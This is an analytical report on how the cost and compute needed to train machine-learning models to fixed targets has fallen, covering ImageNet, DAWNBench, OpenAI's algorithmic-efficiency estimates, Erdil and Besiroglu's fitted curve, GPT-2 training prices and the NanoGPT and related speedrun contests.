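Price-performance rose fivefold from the P100 to the V100, then 3.3-fold over the next five years, or about 1.3-fold a year. Tensor cores account for much of the first jump. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also treats tensor cores and number formats designed for machine learning as additions to the underlying trend. These figures use peak speeds, but the ImageNet entry of January 2018 probably reached only about a twentieth of the V100's peak.

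Epoch AI's more recent *Chip performance per dollar* gives a similar long-run rate. It finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times more cost-effective after nine years, or about 1.5 times per year. It also finds that the average buyer gets less performance per dollar than the best chip offers, because Nvidia, which receives most of the spending, charges high margins. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, which cloud rental prices have to cover.

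These rates are close to the 1.4 times a year at which the ImageNet price fell after September 2018, but that figure is based on only three prices. The first drop, from $12.60 to $7.43, also had little to do with new hardware. Alibaba's $7.43 run used V100s, which teams were already renting in January 2018, and its rent per chip was only 16% below Amazon's. Most of the drop came from better software and a shorter training recipe. The match between the rates may be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that the ImageNet price will keep following the price of chips.

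### Costs outside the price

Teams could submit the best of several runs. When Coleman and colleagues ran fast.ai's ImageNet entry five times, one run fell short of 93% accuracy. If 80% of runs succeed, the expected cost of training a network that reaches 93% is $90.50, compared with $72.40 for a single run. For fast.ai's fastest CIFAR-10 entry, five of ten runs failed to reach the required accuracy.

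Finding the recipe cost more than running it, though nobody seems to have published the total. Howard says that Amazon gave the team credits and that Shaw wrote software to run many experiments in parallel on spot machines. A hundred full-length trials at $25 each would have cost $2,500, more than twice the contest's starting price. Ten days of one engineer's time, at an assumed $500 a day, would have cost $5,000. The price also excludes Google's search for AmoebaNet-D.

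The price is also specific to the 93% accuracy target. Of the 27 entries in Stanford DAWN's list, 13 passed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or fewer than 50 of the 50,000 validation images. Coleman and colleagues found that aggressive learning-rate schedules could reach 91% or 92% up to twice as fast, but then never reached 93%. A recipe tuned for one target can fail at a slightly higher one, so $7.43 is a poor guide to the cost of reaching 94%.

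For ImageNet, these costs fell mostly on the first team, and later teams could use the recipe for free. Every image-classification entry in the contest's first round came with code, and Coleman and colleagues could generally reproduce the results. The half-precision method, which most people had failed to get working, became a single line of code in fast.ai's free software. For anyone who wants to train the same network on the same data, the real cost is close to the price of one run, plus a few hours of work and perhaps a failed attempt.

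The reply is weaker when the task changes. Super-convergence worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet, so a team with different images or a higher target may have to repeat part of the search. The reply also depends on the first team publishing its recipe. DAWNBench entrants mostly published theirs, but the AI Index reported in 2025 that companies were disclosing less and less about how they train their models.

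## How much less computation a fixed ImageNet accuracy needs

Counting operations instead of dollars isolates the savings from better methods, because the count doesn't depend on chip prices, rental terms or utilisation. In the best-known count for ImageNet, Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years. Together, the two gains would have made the same result about 480 times cheaper.

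### Re-training published networks

The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of a freely available copy of AlexNet. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, but research teams crop the test photographs in different ways, and Hernandez and Brown tested every network on a single central square. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly with the standard settings of the PyTorch software library, and noted how many epochs each one took to match AlexNet. The compute then follows from a product:

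**training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed**

AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations to classify one image. Training it for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images takes 8.9 × 10^16 operations for the forward passes, and including the backward passes triples this to 2.7 × 10^17. EfficientNet-b0, a Google network from 2019, takes 0.39 billion operations per image and matches AlexNet's accuracy after four epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10^15, which is 44 times less than AlexNet's. These figures count each multiply-and-add as one operation, which doesn't affect the ratio.

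The table shows each network that set a new record for low compute. The reductions in compute come from Hernandez and Brown, and the dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of such records.

| Network | Date | Billion FLOP per image | Epochs needed | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from fewer FLOP per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
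| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much computation per image as AlexNet, but it needs so many fewer epochs to reach the same accuracy that its total training computation is 4.3 times lower. The ShuffleNets save computation mainly by using very little per image, and as a result they need more epochs than GoogLeNet. EfficientNet-b0 uses half as much computation per image as AlexNet and needs the fewest epochs of any network in the study.

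The 16-month halving time is an average over uneven progress. No network improved on GoogLeNet for 31 months, and then four networks in just over two years each reduced the required computation further.

Many of the better-known networks set no efficiency record. ResNet-50 needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1% accuracy, and VGG-11 needed 1.4 times more. Both are much more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, but the measurement covers only the compute needed to reach the target.

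### Where the saving came from

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to five changes in network design, but they ran few experiments to separate the effects. They use GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain as a rough estimate of the benefit of sparsity, which means connecting each unit to only some of the units before it. In its inventors' tests, batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs during training, cut the compute needed to reach a different target 14-fold. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy cut compute 2.1-fold. Automated design search probably explains much of EfficientNet's 1.8-fold advantage over ShuffleNet. They give no separate figure for residual connections, the shortcuts that ResNet-50 introduced.

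Multiplying the four factors gives about 230, five times the measured total, so they must overlap or depend on the network used to measure them. That dependence can be strong. For example, Hernandez and Brown couldn't get a ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalization.

### How firm the 44 is

The result is sensitive to how long AlexNet trained, because AlexNet reached 79.1% only at the end of its run, while the later networks passed that mark on the way to higher accuracy. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, so the last 28 epochs used almost a third of the compute to gain 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if AlexNet's training had stopped at 62 epochs, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 30 instead of 44.

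The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. The standard schedule keeps the learning rate constant for 30 epochs and then cuts it to a tenth, which produces a sudden jump in accuracy. Under that schedule, many networks matched AlexNet at exactly 31 epochs, whatever their design. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

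With the smooth learning-rate schedule, ResNet-50 needed eight epochs and used 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet. If it was one of the networks that previously needed 31 epochs, it would have used 1.7 times more compute than AlexNet under the old schedule. Part of the apparent progress in network design is therefore progress in choosing the learning rate, which is a real saving but didn't require a new network.

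Hernandez and Brown didn't train EfficientNet, the last point on the curve. Its creators supplied the number of epochs, after running it with a shorter warm-up than usual. The number is also very small and rounded to a whole epoch. Three epochs would have given a 59-fold saving, and five a 36-fold saving.

The halving time varies less than the total saving because it depends on the saving's logarithm. Dividing seven years by the number of halvings gives a halving time of 15 months for a 44-fold saving and 17 months for a 30-fold saving. Leaving out EfficientNet and stopping at ShuffleNet v2 gives 16 months. If the true saving were 11-fold, a quarter of the 44-fold estimate, the halving time would be 24 months. A range of 15 to 24 months is a fairer summary of this experiment than 16 months alone.

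### The check at ResNet-50 level

Hernandez and Brown worried that another accuracy target might give a very different rate, so they made a rougher comparison at 92.9% top-5 accuracy, essentially the DAWNBench target. EfficientNet-b1, a larger version of b0, reached it in 71 epochs. They report a tenfold reduction in computation relative to ResNet-50 over four years, which gives a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to 16 months.

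However, a tenfold saving in four years means a halving every 14 months. OpenAI's list of records contains a further inconsistency. It gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet, a ratio of 23, beside a stated saving of 10. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP.)

The 0.75 figure probably leaves out the backward pass. Spread over 71 epochs, it comes to 0.71 billion operations per image. If the backward pass used two-thirds of those, only 0.24 billion would remain for the forward pass, less than the 0.39 billion that the smaller EfficientNet-b0 needs. Tripling the figure to include the backward pass gives a 7.6-fold saving, or a halving about every 16 months over four years. The 17-month halving time therefore looks more reliable than the tenfold saving.

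Nobody seems to have extended either record. OpenAI invited other researchers to submit improvements, but a January 2025 copy of the list shows no changes since June 2020, and EfficientNet is still its latest ImageNet entry.

### Reasons to think 44 is too low

Hernandez and Brown believe they underestimated progress, chiefly because their measurement starts with AlexNet. Scaling up earlier methods to match AlexNet might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the measurement leaves out that saving. OpenAI's announcement of the results describes such breakthroughs as reducing the compute needed from a "totally infeasible" amount to a merely large one. This is a good argument that total progress was larger, but it doesn't change how quickly the compute needed for a result falls after someone first achieves it, which is the rate that matters for how fast a capability spreads.

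They also point out that the comparison favours AlexNet. Its designers chose its size for roughly this accuracy, while the later networks were designed for higher accuracy and were tuned little for fast learning early in training. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial parameters than the original, which would have reduced the computation needed to train it. Both biases plausibly lower the measured gain, though nobody has measured by how much.

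Their list also includes lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips. These make training cheaper, but in the cost identity they raise peak speed or utilisation rather than reducing the number of operations. Anyone who includes them in the 44-fold reduction and then multiplies by the improvement in hardware will count them twice.

The count covers only one final training run, and leaving out the automated search that produced EfficientNet makes the efficiency gain look larger. ImageNet was also one of the most heavily studied problems in AI, and Hernandez and Brown expect similar rates only on tasks that attract similar investment. They found faster gains in translation and game-playing, though over shorter periods.

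### A curve fitted to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used data on more than a hundred published ImageNet models rather than training their own. They collected each model's accuracy, training compute and number of training images, then fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, data and year. They left out later copies of old networks, which may benefit from newer software. They also left out networks found by automated search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold saving.

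The equation is:

**logit(P) = logit(σ(C) × σ(D)) + random error**

P is top-1 accuracy. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and logit is its inverse. C measures how much the available compute can achieve with the methods of a given year, and D does the same for data:

**C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)**

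**D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images ÷ 1.28 million)**

For AlexNet in 2012, the last two terms in each line are zero, so σ(C) is 0.709 and σ(D) is 0.856. Their product gives a predicted accuracy of 60.7%, a little below AlexNet's actual 63%. Using a thousand times more compute with 2012 methods raises the prediction to 75%. Using 2022 methods with AlexNet's compute instead raises it to 81%.

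The two fractions multiply, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Even with unlimited compute, where σ(C) approaches 1, accuracy can't exceed σ(D), which is 85.6% for 2012 methods and ImageNet's own training images.

The halving time comes from comparing two coefficients. Halving the compute lowers C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, and each year of better methods raises C by 0.159. Better methods therefore make up for a halving in about 0.67 years, or eight months. To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to randomly resampled versions of the data. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The widely quoted figure of nine months comes from this average.

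That interval is very wide. Over seven years, halving every 25.4 months reduces the computation needed tenfold, while halving every 3.55 months reduces it 13-million-fold. The dataset is small, and several different sets of coefficients fit it about equally well. To avoid unrealistic values, Erdil and Besiroglu added a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. They also assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few early models to estimate how the rate changed. They warn against reading the result as evidence that progress was constant.

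### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu used the same equation to divide the gains in accuracy between compute, data and algorithms. Going from AlexNet to a later network means changing the year, the compute and the data, and the gain from each change depends on which changes came before it. More compute, for example, helps less if better methods have already brought σ(C) close to 1. They therefore averaged each factor's contribution over all six possible orders, which gives what game theory calls the Shapley value.

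| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet-50, and BiT-L and ViT-e are much larger networks trained on far more images. Algorithms account for most of the early improvement but less of the later improvement, when developers were spending heavily on scale. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the work by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), attributes roughly 45% of the overall improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

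"Algorithms" in this division means any improvement over the years that more compute or more images don't account for. Most of that improvement was in the use of compute. The yearly gain in the use of data, the 0.019 in the equation for D, is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Easy and hard thresholds

If the compute needed for a fixed accuracy had halved every nine months, it would have fallen about 650-fold in seven years, but Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold reduction. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to Hernandez and Brown's low accuracy target. New methods save little compute on an easy target because old methods can reach it with a moderate amount extra. The saving looks much larger on a hard target, which old methods may need an impractical amount of compute to reach.

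To see how large the effect can be, suppose an old method needs 100 times as much compute each time it halves its error, while a method from five years later needs 10 times as much. Both reach 60% accuracy with one unit of compute.

| Units of compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 72% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 97.5% |

For the same two methods, five years apart, the halving time depends on the target accuracy. To reach 80%, the old method needs 100 units of computation and the new one needs 10, a tenfold reduction and a halving time of 18 months. To reach 90%, the old method needs 10,000 units and the new one needs 100, a hundredfold reduction and a halving time of nine months.

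The effect depends on the two curves having different slopes. If the new method matched all the old one's results with a tenth of the compute, the saving would be tenfold at every accuracy.

VGG-11 needs 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach 79.1% accuracy, so it is less efficient at that target. But in Hernandez and Brown's training, VGG-11 reached 86.8%, while AlexNet levelled off at about 79%. If the target had been 85%, AlexNet would probably never have reached it, even with more training, and the measured saving would have had no upper limit.

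Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times from their fitted equation at five levels of top-1 accuracy to test how large the effect is on ImageNet.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

They conclude that the choice of threshold can change the estimate by a factor of about ten. Nearly all of that range comes from the last row, since the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4 between 60% and 84%. The last row is also doubtful. Applying the published coefficients to ImageNet's own images over the ten years from 2012 closely reproduces the first four rows but gives no answer at 88%, because even unlimited compute would reach only 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022. The 0.7-month figure must depend on some other assumption, perhaps a larger training set.

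The table also shows that the accuracy threshold explains little of the gap between the 16-month and nine-month halving times. At 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, the fitted equation gives 7.7 months, less than half of 16. Hernandez and Brown's halving time also barely changed when they raised the target to ResNet-50's level, which corresponds to about 76% top-1 accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that their method captures improvements in the software that runs calculations on chips, which Hernandez and Brown's method misses. This only partly works, because faster software shortens the time a calculation takes without reducing the number of operations. Software could still have affected their result, because they estimated some networks' compute from chip time, often assuming 30% utilisation. If real utilisation rose over the decade, that assumption would make later networks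 seem to need less compute than they did, and the equation would count the difference as algorithmic progress.

Chance may explain the rest of the difference between the two results. Sixteen months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu call the results consistent. The direct measurement deserves more weight for AlexNet-level accuracy because it comes from actual training runs. For higher accuracies and later years, the fitted curve covers many more networks, but its estimate of the rate is very uncertain.

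### Nine months and "93% accuracy"

Later publications mostly repeat these figures correctly, though often without the accuracy level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the 44-fold and 16-month figures for "a set level of performance" in image classification, without identifying that level as AlexNet's. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) likewise reports the nine-month figure for a certain level of performance, which fairly describes the fitted rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites Erdil and Besiroglu among several estimates of efficiency on fixed tasks and notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

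Pilz and colleagues write in their executive summary that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which is a more specific claim than Erdil and Besiroglu's work supports. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single rate to networks of many accuracies, without tying it to a particular threshold. They also used top-1 accuracy, and 93% top-1 is above the maximum their equation allows for a network trained only on ImageNet's images. The 93% probably comes from the DAWNBench contest, whose prices appear a few lines earlier in the same summary. In the body of the paper, Pilz and colleagues correctly report the nine-month figure without specifying an accuracy.

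Hernandez and Brown provide the direct estimate for 93% top-5 accuracy, a halving of the required compute every 17 months. Choosing between this rate and a nine-month halving changes how much of the 242-fold fall in price from 2017 to 2021 is explained by lower compute requirements. Halving every nine months would cut the required compute 40-fold over those four years, leaving a factor of about six to be explained by cheaper chips, lower rents and higher utilisation. Halving every 17 months would cut it sevenfold and leave a factor of about 34.

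## Cost records for other benchmarks

The ImageNet price fell 88-fold in its first eleven months, but only about 1.4-fold a year after that. DAWNBench also tracked dollar prices for two smaller tasks. Hernandez and Brown counted computing operations, rather than dollars, for translation, the board game Go and the video game Dota 2.

The newer records mostly concern language models. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's prices for training GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019. Since 2024, volunteers have competed in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) and *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describe similar contests for networks that make predictions from single tables and from linked database tables, respectively.

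| Task and fixed target | First figure | Later figure | Period | Fall per year | Same hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94% accuracy | $0.26 | $0.02 | April 2018 to May 2019 | 11 times | Same type of chip |
| SQuAD, F1 score of 0.75 | $5.78 | $0.57 | October 2017 to December 2018 | 7 times | No |
| Translation, Seq2Seq level | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP | 2014 to 2017 | 4 times | Counts operations |
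| Translation, GNMT level | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 2016 to 2017 | 9 times | Counts operations |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero level | 8 units of compute | 1 unit | About a year | 8 times | Counts operations |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five level | 5 units of compute | 1 unit | Two months | Too short to say | Counts operations |
| GPT-2, full size | $43,000 | $73 | 2019 to January 2026 | 2.5 times | No |
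| NanoGPT, loss of 3.28 | 45 min | 81.2 s | May 2024 to May 2026 | 5.8 times | Yes, 8 H100s |
| Tabular model | 74.3 min | 0.92 min | To June 2026 | Start date unclear | Yes, one L40S |
| Relational model | 41.3 min | 5.1 min | To October 2026 | Start date unclear | Yes, one H200 |

### CIFAR-10 and SQuAD

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, DAWNBench required 94% accuracy. Stanford DAWN lists training costs of $0.26 for fast.ai's run in April 2018, $0.06 for a run by David Page of the company myrtle.ai that November, and $0.02 for Baidu's in May 2019. All three teams used a single V100, so the 13-fold fall came from better methods and lower rental prices. Because the costs are rounded to whole cents, the $0.02 could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents, which puts the fall between about 10-fold and 17-fold.

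The starting price was probably higher than $0.26. DAWNBench had opened six months earlier, and the published table shows only the five cheapest entries. The fast.ai entry is fifth, so any entry missing from the table cost at least as much.

The cost of training a CIFAR-10 classifier seems to have fallen more slowly after 2019. In 2024, Keller Jordan trained one to 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on a single A100. That run would cost 0.37 cents at $4.05 an hour, or 0.14 cents at $1.50. The cost was 2 cents in 2019, so it fell by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year.

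SQuAD tests whether a program can find the answer to a question in a passage of text. Its F1 score measures how much the words of the program's answer overlap with those of a human answer. The price fell tenfold between 2017 and 2018, but the initial $5.78 run was easy to improve on because it used ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

One team trained a network called DrQA on several types of chip, and the faster chips weren't always cheaper to use. In September 2018, its run cost $3.09 on a V100 and $1.23 on the much older K80. Amazon charged $3.06 an hour for the V100 and $0.90 for the K80, so the runs took about 61 and 82 minutes. The V100 was about a third faster but cost more than three times as much per hour. In December, the team completed a run for $0.57 in 57 minutes on a cheaper chip, the P4.

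The SQuAD price probably kept falling after the dollar record stopped. In March 2019 another team trained FastFusionNet to the same score in under 19 minutes on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card. The run isn't among the five cheapest, presumably because it had no cloud price. Lambda's ImageNet entry that August implies a rent of about $1.50 an hour for four of these cards. At a quarter of that rent for one card, the FastFusionNet run would have cost about 12 cents, almost 50 times less than the first entry.

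### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown compared the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with Seq2Seq, a 2014 system that translated English into French. The Transformer's standard version used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for its whole training run and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The saving is:

**4.0 × 10^19 ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61**

The 20% figure came from the Transformer's designers and is approximate. If the true figure were 30%, the saving would be 40-fold, and the halving time would rise only from 6.1 to 6.7 months. A similar calculation gives a ninefold saving in one year over GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system.

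Both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they measure the effect of one unusually successful invention. A forecaster who extrapolates a fourfold yearly fall from these figures has to assume that inventions with as large an effect will keep arriving every few years.

Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched its predecessor at Go, AlphaGo Zero, with an eighth of the compute about a year later. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached the older program's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps.

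The Dota result covers an even shorter period. OpenAI trained its Dota program, OpenAI Five, over ten months. Two months after that program's match, it trained a new copy to the same skill with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every two months would be a 15,625-fold fall in a year, which is unrealistic. The training conditions also differed. Updates changed the game about every two weeks during the original training, so the program had to keep adapting, while the second run used only the final version.

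Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota rates cover short periods and reflect the work of single research groups, so they don't compare well with the rate for image recognition. The same warning partly applies to translation, because Google researchers built all three systems. Hernandez and Brown also note that rapid early gains could still have a large effect on the long-run rate. After the eightfold gain in Go, a further threefold gain over the next five years would be enough to beat the long-run rate for image recognition.

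### The price of GPT-2

The cost of training GPT-2 is the closest language-model equivalent of the ImageNet price, since several people have repeated the training and published what they paid. The 2024 prices in this table come from Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* and from Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the speedrun's documentation. The time in the last row comes from Mintlify, and the price is calculated here at the same $24 an hour as the January run.

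| Date | Cost | Hardware | Test used to match GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $43,000 | 32 TPU v3s | Original model |
| 2024 | $672 or $576 | 8 H100s | HellaSwag |
| October 2024 | $233 | 8 H100s | HellaSwag |
| January 2026 | $73 | 8 H100s | CORE |
| February 2026 | $66 | 8 H100s | CORE |

The two prices in the second row are for the same reproduction by Karpathy, which used his llm.c software. They are consistent with a 24-hour run at $3.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. The 2026 runs use nanochat, his newer training code, which includes many improvements from the speedrun.

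The starting price is less certain than the later ones. Karpathy multiplies 32 TPU v3 chips by 168 hours and $8 an hour, but Gundlach gives $8 as the hourly rent of a whole TPU v3 device, which contains four chips. Karpathy probably means 32 devices. If OpenAI used only 32 chips, the original run would have cost about $10,750, and the drop to $73 would be 147-fold instead of the roughly 600-fold that Karpathy reports.

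The test also changed from HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible ending for a short description, to CORE, which combines 22 tests. Karpathy's 2024 run reached GPT-2's HellaSwag score using under 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of selected educational web text, while he estimates that GPT-2 was originally trained on 100 billion. Gundlach points out that the newer text may be closer to what HellaSwag tests. If so, part of the saving could disappear on a different test. This makes the comparison less exact than DAWNBench's, where every entrant trained and tested on the same images.

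Gundlach also divides the fall from $50,000 to $672 into its causes. He credits cheaper hardware with a factor of 10 and better use of data with a factor of 3, leaving about 2.5 for higher utilisation and other software gains. (He states 2.25, but $50,000 ÷ 30 ÷ $672 is 2.5.)

The hardware factor is probably too high because it is based on a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which Nvidia quotes for 16-bit arithmetic on networks where half the parameters are zero. The peak for an ordinary network is half that, which lowers the hardware gain to about 5.5-fold and raises the remainder to about 4.5. Gundlach says his inputs could be off by a factor of four, which is enough to make the remainder either trivial or large.

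The cost evidence for GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, is much weaker than for GPT-2, because it relies on a seller's prediction, not completed and tested training runs. A 2020 estimate put GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million. In 2022 MosaicML, which sold training software and services, claimed that customers could get the same quality for about a tenth of that, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The claim depended on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's quality from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. According to the formula, a smaller model trained on more text would match GPT-3.

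### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun started from a 45-minute run of Karpathy's code on eight H100s in May 2024. Entrants train a language model of about 124 million parameters until its average loss on a fixed set of web text is 3.28 or less. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token. A loss of 3.28 means the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 27.

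As of early 2025, the rules listed on Ecosyste.ms let entrants change almost anything about the network and its training except the stream of text. Loss varies slightly between runs, so entrants must submit enough of them to show, at a 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. DAWNBench, by contrast, accepted a single successful run.

The recorded time excludes compilation, in which the software prepares efficient instructions for the chips. In early 2025 this took around five minutes the first time someone ran the code, longer than the training. Before a rule change that February, entrants could use about 25 untimed minutes of extra compilation to save about three seconds of training. At $24 an hour for the machine, an 81.2-second run costs 54 cents, but five minutes of compilation would add another $2.

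The largest savings in the published history all came in the contest's first six months.

| Date | Main change | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, new way to encode word order | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43 times |
| October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 times |
| October 2024 | Several changes to the network and its starting parameters | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47 times |
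| November 2024 | Extra shortcuts between layers, smaller adjustments | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 1.32 times |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43 times |

Muon is a new optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the parameters. It rescales each adjustment so that no single direction dominates, which lets the model learn the same amount from about a third less text than with the usual method. FlexAttention is a software library that lets the model relate each word in a long text to only selected earlier words. The speed-ups from these five records multiply to a fivefold gain, and dozens of smaller ones account for the rest of the 33-fold total.

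METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used an AI coding assistant to classify the 77 records up to March 2026, by which time training time had fallen 31-fold. Techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adaptations of existing ideas multiplied that speedup by 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun multiplied it by a further 1.6. Applying or adapting existing knowledge therefore made training about 20 times faster.

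The causes of the speed-up also differ from those for ImageNet. Utilisation may have risen tenfold for ImageNet, whereas Karpathy's starting code for NanoGPT already used the chips well. By early 2025, the NanoGPT record needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, almost 14 times fewer, and took a fifteenth of the time, so the time per token had barely changed. Gundlach likewise finds that savings other than fewer FLOP contributed only a factor of about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026.

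### The latest records

*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students lowered the record from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds in May 2026. They tried about two dozen sets of changes, most of which made things worse. The one that worked lets each part of the network's attention mechanism learn how much repeated information to remove from its output. This improved the loss just enough to cut training from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410. Without this change, removing 30 steps had made the run faster, but the loss missed the target.

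Training speed can vary between machines with the same chips. When the students ran the previous record on eight H100s from another provider, it took 85.9 seconds, four seconds longer than its official time. That difference is about seven times their improvement, so entries are comparable only if someone times them on the same machines.

*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published by the AI research company Recursive on 11 June 2026, claims a state-of-the-art result in small-model training speed from the company's automated research system. BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* gives the time as 77.5 seconds, compared with a previous record of 79.7. This is the company's own claim, and it would raise the overall speed-up only from about 34-fold to 35-fold.

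Further improvement is expensive compared with the cost of a run. METR (2026) estimated in July that each additional 1% speed-up takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. A 1% speed-up saves about half a cent on a 54-cent run, so it would take over 460,000 runs to recover the labour cost. At the same cost per speed-up, halving the time again would take about 69 of them and $170,000 of labour. People keep competing because the methods may be useful elsewhere and because they enjoy holding the record.

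### Fast starts and later gains

NanoGPT's record training time at first fell much as ImageNet's did. It dropped 15-fold between May 2024 and January 2025, halving about every two months. It then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A forecaster looking at the record during those months might have concluded that the easy speedups were gone.

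Progress then resumed, and the record fell from about three minutes in July 2025 to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, halving about every nine months. This was much slower than in the first phase but faster than the ImageNet price fell after 2018. The faster decline may be partly due to more effort, since the NanoGPT contest stayed popular for longer than DAWNBench did.

The cost of training GPT-2 fell about 75-fold in the five years to Karpathy's $576 run, or roughly 2.4 times a year. Over the next 18 months it fell to $73, or about four times a year. The faster fall came after Karpathy and the speedrun's entrants started working on the problem in public. The series has no prices between 2019 and 2024, so GPT-2 may have been cheap to train well before anyone recorded doing it.

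A yearly rate can depend as much on the starting date as on the size of the saving. Gundlach spreads a roughly 30-fold speedrun gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release and gets about 1.6 times a year. Spread over the two years of the contest, the same gain is between five and six times a year. The slower rate better reflects how quickly methods improved, since METR's classification shows that most of the savings came from existing ideas, while the faster rate describes how quickly a motivated group can apply those ideas.

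A weak starting program can also make the early fall in cost look steeper. The tabular contest's first run processed one dataset at a time and used 32-bit arithmetic throughout. The record run is 81 times faster. It trains on 3,648 datasets instead of 80,576, a 22-fold reduction, and processes each one about 3.7 times faster. Some of these gains came from correcting choices that a team trying to save money would probably not have made.

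A contest's timing rules can also limit what its record times show. The record run in the relational contest takes 305.63 seconds, of which 123 go to training and 183 to checking the result. The model passes the target at the first scheduled check, with a score of 0.871 against the required 0.816. It probably reached the target earlier, but the contest can't record that. Even instant training would cut the total time by a factor of only 1.7 unless checking also got faster.

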